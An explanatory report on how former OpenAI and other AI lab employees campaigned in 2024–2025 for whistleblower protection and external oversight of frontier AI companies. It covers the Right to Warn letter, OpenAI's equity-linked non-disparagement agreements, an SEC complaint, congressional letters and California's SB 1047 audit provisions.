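# Former AI lab employees' public advocacy for mandatory external oversight, 2024 to 2025

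## How AI companies were overseen in 2024, and what the former employees wanted changed

In 2024 and 2025 former employees of OpenAI and a few other AI companies argued in public against letting those companies check their own safety work. They wrote open letters, gave evidence to the US Senate and filed a brief in a lawsuit. Some current employees joined them, several anonymously. The companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are usually called frontier AI companies. The standard examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The former employees wanted external oversight, meaning checks by someone the company does not control, such as a regulator, an auditor or an outside tester.

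### Promises and contracts

In the spring of 2024, no US law required frontier AI companies to let outsiders test their models or audit their safety work. The nearest thing to a national standard was a list of voluntary commitments from July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names the seven companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which people deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails, and public reports on each major new model. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, left the design of the testing to the companies, and set no penalty for a breach. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards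 binding obligations.

Britain had gone a little further by creating a public body, the AI Safety Institute, to do the testing. Around the summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their newest models before release. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (17 May 2024) reported that three out of four major developers had not given the requested access. The Center for AI Safety, citing a report in Politico, named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with Google DeepMind as the exception. Wired-Gov recorded that a committee of British MPs raised the same concern later that month.

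It is hard to say who had broken a promise. The exact terms never became public, and Meta is on the list of companies that withheld access but not among the four that the Ada Lovelace Institute listed as having promised it. The UK AI Safety Institute gave a more positive account, saying that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts can both be true. Either way, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, the testers had no legal power to stop a release or attach conditions to it.

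### Five different checks

The former employees asked for different remedies at different times, and people outside the field easily confuse them.

Third-party testing is the evaluation of a model's capabilities and safeguards by an outsider, before or after release. The best-known early case came before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examine whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited this as an example of outside evaluation in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). The testers later formed a separate organisation called METR. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published around the end of May 2024, METR asked readers not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular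 tasks), and they never had the final version. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell anyone outside the company what they found and no formal expectation that their findings would affect the release.

In a third-party audit, the auditor examines the company as well as the model, checking whether the company meets a stated standard or follows its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, advocates such audits and so is an interested party, but the definition is precise.

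In a safety update of 21 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it would not release a model scoring above "Medium" on its risk scale until safeguards had brought the score back down. An internal advisory group made recommendations, company leadership made the final decision, and the board oversaw it. More than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, then the newest model, and could report on how it behaved. An auditor checking whether the leadership followed its advisory group would have needed the group's recommendations, records of the decision and interviews with staff. Even in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They found that companies usually granted non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw.

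A disclosure duty, by contrast, requires a company to hand over information but not to let outsiders in. The United States had one in the spring of 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report to the federal government on their training plans, how they protected the model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports went to the government, not the public, and the reporting rule did not require an outsider to run or verify the tests.

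The duty ended when the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order expands federal review of advanced models on a voluntary basis but does not require licensing.

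Whistleblower protection is a legal ban on punishing employees who report specified concerns to specified recipients. It was weak in AI because the specified concerns left out many of the technology's risks. The June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer might learn that colleagues cut short a test for dangerous capabilities to meet a launch date. If no law required the test, cutting it short broke no law, and the engineer may not be protected for reporting it.

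The last of the five, control by a nonprofit board, was particular to OpenAI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a charity fully controlled the for-profit business, that its directors owed their duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AI, and that investors' profits were capped. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was soon back as chief executive (Fortune, 2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that three directors who had focused on safety lost their seats. Helen Toner, who served on the board from 2021 until that November, said in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". A board of this kind is not external oversight, since its directors are part of the organisation they supervise. It does give outsiders a way to hold the company to account, because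 a state attorney general can enforce the legal duties of a charity's directors.

The June 2024 letter asked companies to stop silencing and punishing critics and to open channels for reporting risks, but it did not ask for mandatory tests or audits. Former and current employees then backed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Toner recommended disclosure duties, whistleblower protection and audits by federally licensed auditors, while the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders focused on required third-party testing. In 2025 the campaign turned to whether OpenAI's charity would keep control when the company restructured.

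### Who left, and what they had seen

Most of the speakers were part of a run of departures from OpenAI. Saunders had spent three years there on the team that became "Superalignment", which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in February 2024, according to Hendrix (2024) in *Transcript*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April. In mid-May the two heads of Superalignment, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned within hours of each other, and Fortune was already asking whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". Leike gave his reasons publicly. Lawfare quoted him as writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

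Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August only about 16 remained of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He made this count himself after leaving the company. He did not claim to know everyone's motives, but described people "individually giving up" without coordinating. Not everyone who left became a campaigner. Sutskever founded a company, and Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, as Fortune reported that October. None of the three signed the June letter under his own name.

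The people who spoke out knew things that no outsider could look up, most clearly about security. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls". Saunders, who was working there at the time, described in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not date these gaps in security, so the two statements do not necessarily contradict each other outright. But a senator who had heard only Altman's account had no reason to ask about the gaps, and an outside tester who reached GPT-4 through a normal user connection would not have found them.

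It was just as hard for outsiders to see how deadlines affected safety work. Saunders accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Toner said that some companies, which she did not name, did only as much safety work as they could fit in before a launch date, when they should have used a clear safety standard to decide when to launch. OpenAI lent this some support in its May 2024 update, where it acknowledged that it would need to allow "additional time for safety testing before major launches".

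Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard these witnesses, gave another reason to listen to them. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, he said that executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and these witnesses had less of one. This is a fair point, though it would apply less well to former employees who had joined a competitor.

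Former employees' experience supports some of their claims better than others. Saunders was well placed to know whether staff could get around an access control, but his view that AGI might arrive in as little as three years was a forecast, and other experts disagreed. Goldman reported in August 2024 that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the danger to humanity was overhyped and AGI was decades away. They feared laws that would stifle innovation and punish the developers of models, when they saw the real problems in how people applied them. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". None of these replies addressed whether staff could once have easily stolen GPT-4. An inspection could have settled that question, but no inspector had the right to carry one out.

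### What would count as influence

Several of the changes the former employees asked for later happened in some form, but that alone doesn't show that their advocacy caused them. The evidence for their influence falls into three grades.

A change is *cited* when an official document from the process that led to it, such as a court order, a legislative analysis or an attorney general's statement, refers to the advocates. It is *credited* when someone who made the decision names the advocates as a reason. It is *later* when it came after the advocacy and resembles what the advocates asked for, but nothing else connects the two.

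A citation by officials proves only that they had the argument available, since they might have made the same decision without it. The full June 2024 letter is in the Senate's records, but that isn't a citation by officials, because Saunders attached the letter to his own testimony. Credit from a politician is also weak evidence, because the politician may find it convenient to thank insiders for a decision made for other reasons.

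In most of the doubtful cases, the only evidence that the former employees influenced a change is that it came after their advocacy. OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee in May 2024, the month Leike resigned and complained publicly. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Altman had also asked for much of what the former employees wanted before they did. In 2023 he urged the US government to consider licensing or registration for the most capable models, along with external testing before release and publication of the results. Executive Order 14110 imposed a reporting duty months before the June letter. A 2025 law requiring companies to disclose their safety work could therefore have been influenced by the former employees, the executive order, or what the companies themselves had once said they would accept.

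### Timeline, June 2024 to December 2025

- **4 June 2024:** Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- **August 2024:** Kokotajlo and Saunders write to State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, criticising OpenAI's opposition to the bill.
- **9 September 2024:** More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies publish a statement supporting SB 1047.
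- **17 September 2024:** Toner, Saunders, Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and David Evan Harris (formerly of Meta) testify at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) hearing.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **11 April 2025:** Twelve former OpenAI employees seek to file an amicus ("friend of the court") brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*.
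- **April 2025:** Former OpenAI employees and others ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring.
- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI announces that its nonprofit will keep control of the business.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, California's law on safety disclosure and whistleblowing at frontier AI companies.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring, and its business becomes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.
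- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law.

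## The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024

### Non-disparagement agreements and vested equity

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's future profits that "vested", or became the employee's own, over time. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees received an agreement that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Vox added that people who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

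This kind of contract is called a non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which covers what employees learned inside the company, it also covers criticism based on public facts. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI on good terms about a year earlier, had no plans to criticise the company. The Decoder quoted him as saying he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

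Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he resigned in April. In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished, he valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He also told Vox about the agreements. A second Vox story, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, described two cases in which people had seven days to decide whether to sign. When one former employee turned down the first offer and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it.

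Altman apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then obtained company documents that made this harder to accept. One separation letter, quoted by mhlakhani (2024), told employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman had signed some of the documents containing these provisions. His signature shows that he had the chance to read the terms, but it doesn't prove that he knew how staff were using them. In an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

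On 23 May 2024 OpenAI began to release people from the non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees but excluded agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. NBC Los Angeles described a memo in which OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so.

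The release left some uncertainty. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, collected accounts from people who had received the emails. OpenAI told some that it was releasing them, and others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, got his release but thought he still could not mention it because he had also promised to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask OpenAI for permission. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded METR, questioned whether an email had legal force, since her contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides.

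The open letter cannot have caused OpenAI's promise to drop these clauses, because the promise came first. Kokotajlo's refusal and his disclosures to Vox are a more likely cause, since Altman's apology came within days of the first story. Kwon said the company had caught the problem about a month before, which would have been around the time Kokotajlo resigned, but OpenAI announced the change only after the press reports.

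### Who signed

Thirteen people signed the letter of 4 June. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them signed by name: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at the company. Kokotajlo said that the current employees feared retaliation. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time. Nanda was also the only signatory who had ever worked at Anthropic.

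The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge.

The signatories did not all have the same complaint. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI and put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Nanda said in a post that thezvi reproduced that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed partly to show that the demands applied to every frontier AI company, not just OpenAI.

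### The argument for a right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* began with risks that AI companies had themselves acknowledged, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems, which might end in human extinction. The signatories then asked, in effect, who could tell whether a company was managing those risks well.

The companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different harms are. The signatories said the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. That was accurate in June 2024, when President Biden's executive order required companies to report to the federal government but not to the public.

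The signatories did not expect companies to fill the gap voluntarily, because companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to change this. They named no company, but readers would have thought of OpenAI's nonprofit board and its failed attempt to remove Altman. That attempt shows that a board with the formal power to remove a chief executive may not be able to make the removal last. It doesn't prove that every special corporate structure would fail, and the letter offers no further evidence on the point.

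The signatories argued that as long as governments lacked effective oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. In his own post, Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for testing models for dangerous capabilities. He considered it thorough and well drafted, but said the teams applying it might not get enough time to do the work properly. He said an employee who saw the company break its own rules would have nobody to tell except the company.

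Going public could breach a confidentiality agreement, and whistleblower law offered little help because it focused on illegal acts. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) later called California's whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, but noted that it covered only reports of lawbreaking. They imagined a company whose safety test shows that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misstates the test results in public. It is uncertain whether this would be illegal, so an employee who reported it to the government might have no remedy if the company fired them.

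*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the letter, makes the same point about companies that release a model without following their own safety policy. A law covering such risks would have precedents. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that federal employees were already protected when they reported "substantial and specific" dangers, and that railroad workers could report hazardous conditions.

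### The four principles

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles, the first of which came directly out of the equity affair. A company would not make or enforce agreements that banned criticism over risks, and it would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. This principle would have ruled out both of OpenAI's threats, to cancel a former employee's equity and to stop them from selling it.

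The second principle called for an anonymous way to report concerns to the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. The anonymity had to be verifiable, so that employees would not have to rely on the company's assurances.

Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism. Current and former staff could raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

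The fourth principle was the most contentious because it dealt with confidential information. Under it, a company would not retaliate against people who made such information public after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release more than necessary, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

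The letter's four principles are promises for companies to make voluntarily. The signatories did not ask for a law, a licence or a mandatory audit, and a company could have adopted every principle while refusing to let outsiders test its models. They also proposed no way to enforce the promises. Bullock and Arnold later made a similar criticism of OpenAI's pledge to stop enforcing its exit agreements. The pledge did not change the law, and any frontier AI company could still write equally broad contracts.

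Some signatories wanted more than the letter proposed. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" should be in charge of the process, and his group also called on lawmakers to regulate the industry. The letter's narrower scope allowed people such as Nanda, who had no complaint against their employer, to sign it.

### Leaks, vague terms and existing channels

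The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. He agreed that whistleblower protections should exist but called the letter a serious error. He argued that disclosing confidential information from a frontier AI company could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would in effect let safety staff make disclosures "at will, based on their own judgement". He thought a narrower request for freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material would have been enough.

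Achiam also worried about trust between safety staff and their colleagues. He said companies had let employees talk openly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that they kept confidential information private. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later publish what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in discussions of launches, knowing that she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that teams may still include people who can block a launch, but it is weaker evidence about people who might disclose confidential information.

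Achiam's phrase "at will" overstates what the signatories asked for, since they made public disclosure a last resort. Saunders and Ziegler explained that the aim was to get companies to build a reporting process that people would use. The risk of disclosures would give a company without an adequate process a reason to create one. But the letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice the employee would decide, so Achiam was partly right. thezvi accepted the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He preferred that employees facing an extreme danger break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball them.

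According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Limiting who may receive a report would address much of this concern. A 2025 federal bill that Bullock and Arnold analysed protects reports about dangers only if they go to appropriate government officials or to people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper, though the letter's signatories had wanted employees to be able to warn the public.

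The signatories also did not define "risk-related" concerns, and their list of risks included inequality and misinformation, so a complaint about almost any AI product might qualify. The 2025 bill uses a stricter standard, a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That would probably cover a failed safety test that managers ignored. Bullock and Arnold thought it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm, which may exclude much of what worried Kokotajlo most. A precise definition makes the right easier to defend, but it leaves out some of the warnings the signatories wanted to protect.

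OpenAI replied that employees already had ways to speak up. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In a longer statement reported in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. It repeated its support for government regulation and said it had released all former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, without mentioning the exception it had announced in May. It also warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and weaken the United States' lead in AI. Google declined to comment.

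These channels did not match the second principle. Altman sat on the Safety and Security Committee with three other board members and five engineering executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The committee could hear concerns, but it was not independent of the people whose decisions might prompt them. A hotline could protect a caller's identity, but OpenAI's statement mentioned no regulator or other outside body that would receive the reports.

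Leopold Aschenbrenner's case suggested that even direct access to the board might not protect an employee. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, said he sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious security incident, and that human resources gave him a warning for it. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information. He said he was told that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. thezvi, who summarised the account, stressed that it was one side of the story and that OpenAI had not responded to it.

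Others doubted whether the group had much to reveal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times story. Kokotajlo had said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. He said some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied using GPT-4 in those tests, but it later reversed its position, according to a letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024). Platformer noted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the allegations seemed thin. Barnes had ranked such agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticism of AI companies, and the release from non-disparagement clauses did not remove them.

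### The complaint to the SEC

The letter's signatories had complained that many dangers were not illegal. A few weeks later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, arguing that OpenAI's contracts broke the law. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the commission's chair on 1 July, which became public on 13 July. The complaint relied on an SEC rule that prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell the commission about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained.

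Kohn's firm listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained violations.
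- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and require it to tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report. OpenAI responded that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, but this did not resolve the separate allegation that employees needed permission to speak to the authorities. Kohn also argued that correcting the contracts was not enough. The SEC had penalised the contractor KBR in 2015 over a restrictive confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to change the wording.

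The complaint had a stronger legal basis than the open letter but a narrower scope. The SEC rule protects people who report violations of securities law, so an engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful model would still need the kind of protection that the June signatories had asked for. Because the whistleblowers stayed anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had also signed the letter.

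### Questions from Congress

Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman on 22 July. According to The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024), they were responding to the newspaper's report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. They asked OpenAI to commit not to enforce non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could punish employees for raising concerns. They went beyond the June letter by asking whether OpenAI would let independent experts assess its systems before release and give government agencies its next foundational model to test. Kohn called the requests "not sufficient" and said that Congress should hold hearings.

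OpenAI replied to the five senators on 31 July. It said that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, that the hotline had existed since March, and that its handbook allowed staff to report to any government agency.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and long-standing critic of restrictive non-disclosure agreements, wrote to OpenAI the next day, citing the open letter by date and the SEC complaint (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The second question concerned the consent requirement. If employees had been asking for permission, OpenAI's records would show how often it had refused.

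On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, pressed OpenAI on its reply to the five senators. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. They also asked whether OpenAI's planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, would let the institute delay or stop a release. They took much of their account of the dispute from press reports, and wrongly attributed to the Right to Warn signatories the statement that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", which came from Kokotajlo's resignation email.

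These three letters show that the former employees' complaints had reached Congress, though as far as is publicly known, only Grassley's and the Warren–Trahan letter mention the open letter. The Washington Post's reporting and the SEC complaint were at least as important as the open letter. Grassley later introduced the federal whistleblower bill of 2025. Bullock and Arnold wrote that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork "helped convince" lawmakers and others that new legislation was needed. This is evidence that the affair as a whole had influence, but it is hard to separate the effect of the open letter from that of the contracts themselves.

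### The committee analysis of SB 1047

The letter left its clearest trace in lawmaking in California, two weeks after publication. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on the bill scheduled for 18 June, opens with the letter's first three paragraphs, including the sentence about corporate governance. It misdates the letter to 2 June and attributes it only to OpenAI employees, leaving out the two signatories from Google DeepMind.

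The analysis mentions the letter on its opening page and also draws on it when discussing the bill. It cites the letter's complaint about companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and says that the bill "seeks to strengthen those obligations". It later repeats the letter's warning about loss of control and human extinction when it calls the amended bill a strong framework for oversight.

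The committee's analysis cited the letter, but that does not show that the signatories changed the bill. The state Senate had already passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 before the letter appeared. The committee proposed new amendments, including mandatory third-party audits from 2028, but audits were not among the letter's four principles. The analysis also drew on earlier public statements about AI risk, one of them signed by Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The case for the bill was older than the letter, though the committee's staff evidently thought a warning from company insiders was a good way to introduce it.

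## The lab employees' letters for California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have turned many of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. In presenting it, the Assembly committee's staff cited the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories had asked companies for commitments in June. In August and September, current and former employees wrote two more public letters, asking California's politicians to make the bill law.

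### What the bill required

The bill covered only the largest models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. President Biden's executive order had used the same computing threshold but set no minimum cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency could revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar figures would rise only with inflation unless the legislature changed them.

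The main duties concerned "critical harms", a term that covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of similar severity

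The bill did not cover misinformation or inequality, which the June signatories had listed among the risks of AI. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

Under SB 1047, a company had to protect a covered model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a "safety and security protocol" before it began training. The protocol had to describe the company's tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical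 harm remained. The bill did not require third-party testing, so the company could do all of the testing itself.

The bill's whistleblower clause addressed much of what the June signatories had complained about. It let employees report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", but added no protection for those who went to a newspaper. It also covered models below the size threshold, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Companies were required to set up an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports each quarter with directors who were not implicated in them.

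The attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. In July the bill had allowed the same fines for any violation from 2026 onwards. Tech Policy Press lists this change among the amendments of 15 August, which followed discussions with the industry. They also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. After the amendments, if a company broke the rules but harmed nobody, the attorney general's main remedy was a court order to comply.

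### How the audit clause changed

On 5 June, the day after the Right to Warn letter appeared, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required very little outside checking. That version made senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, partly by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate", so a company could have decided that no third party was appropriate.

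Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a much stricter requirement. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before it used or released a covered model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors. A company without a certificate could not have released its model, so in practice the certificate would have worked much like a licence. The committee's staff insisted that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", and strictly speaking they were right, since a private auditor would issue the certificate.

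This version lasted about two weeks. The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the certificate and the accreditation scheme with a yearly audit, still starting in 2028. The auditor would report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures, and whether the senior staff responsible for safety had the power to do their job. The developer would send the report to the Frontier Model Division, but a bad report would not in itself stop a release.

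In August legislators also removed the Frontier Model Division. The bill that reached the governor kept the yearly audit and moved its start two years earlier, to 1 January 2026. The developer would hire the auditor, who would check compliance with all the developer's safety duties and could see unredacted documents. The developer would have to publish the auditor's report, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

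California's Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had taken until then, the first year's auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow, and few of those existed in 2024. METR, the best-known outside tester, had recently asked people to stop describing its work as auditing.

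The final version of the audit clause could not have blocked a release, and no state body would have vetted the auditors. But it would have taken effect sooner than the June version, and the public would have seen at least part of the auditors' findings.

### One model under the bill

An imaginary company plans to spend $150 million on 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model for release in March 2026. It starts training in the autumn of 2025. By then it has secured its systems, made sure it can shut the model down and published its protocol, which promises a four-week test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

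The company runs the test in February, stores the results and adds safeguards. Within 30 days of the release, its chief technology officer or someone more senior signs a statement of compliance for the attorney general, with an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause. If somebody steals the model's weights in May, the company must report the theft within 72 hours of learning about it. It must also hire an auditor in 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

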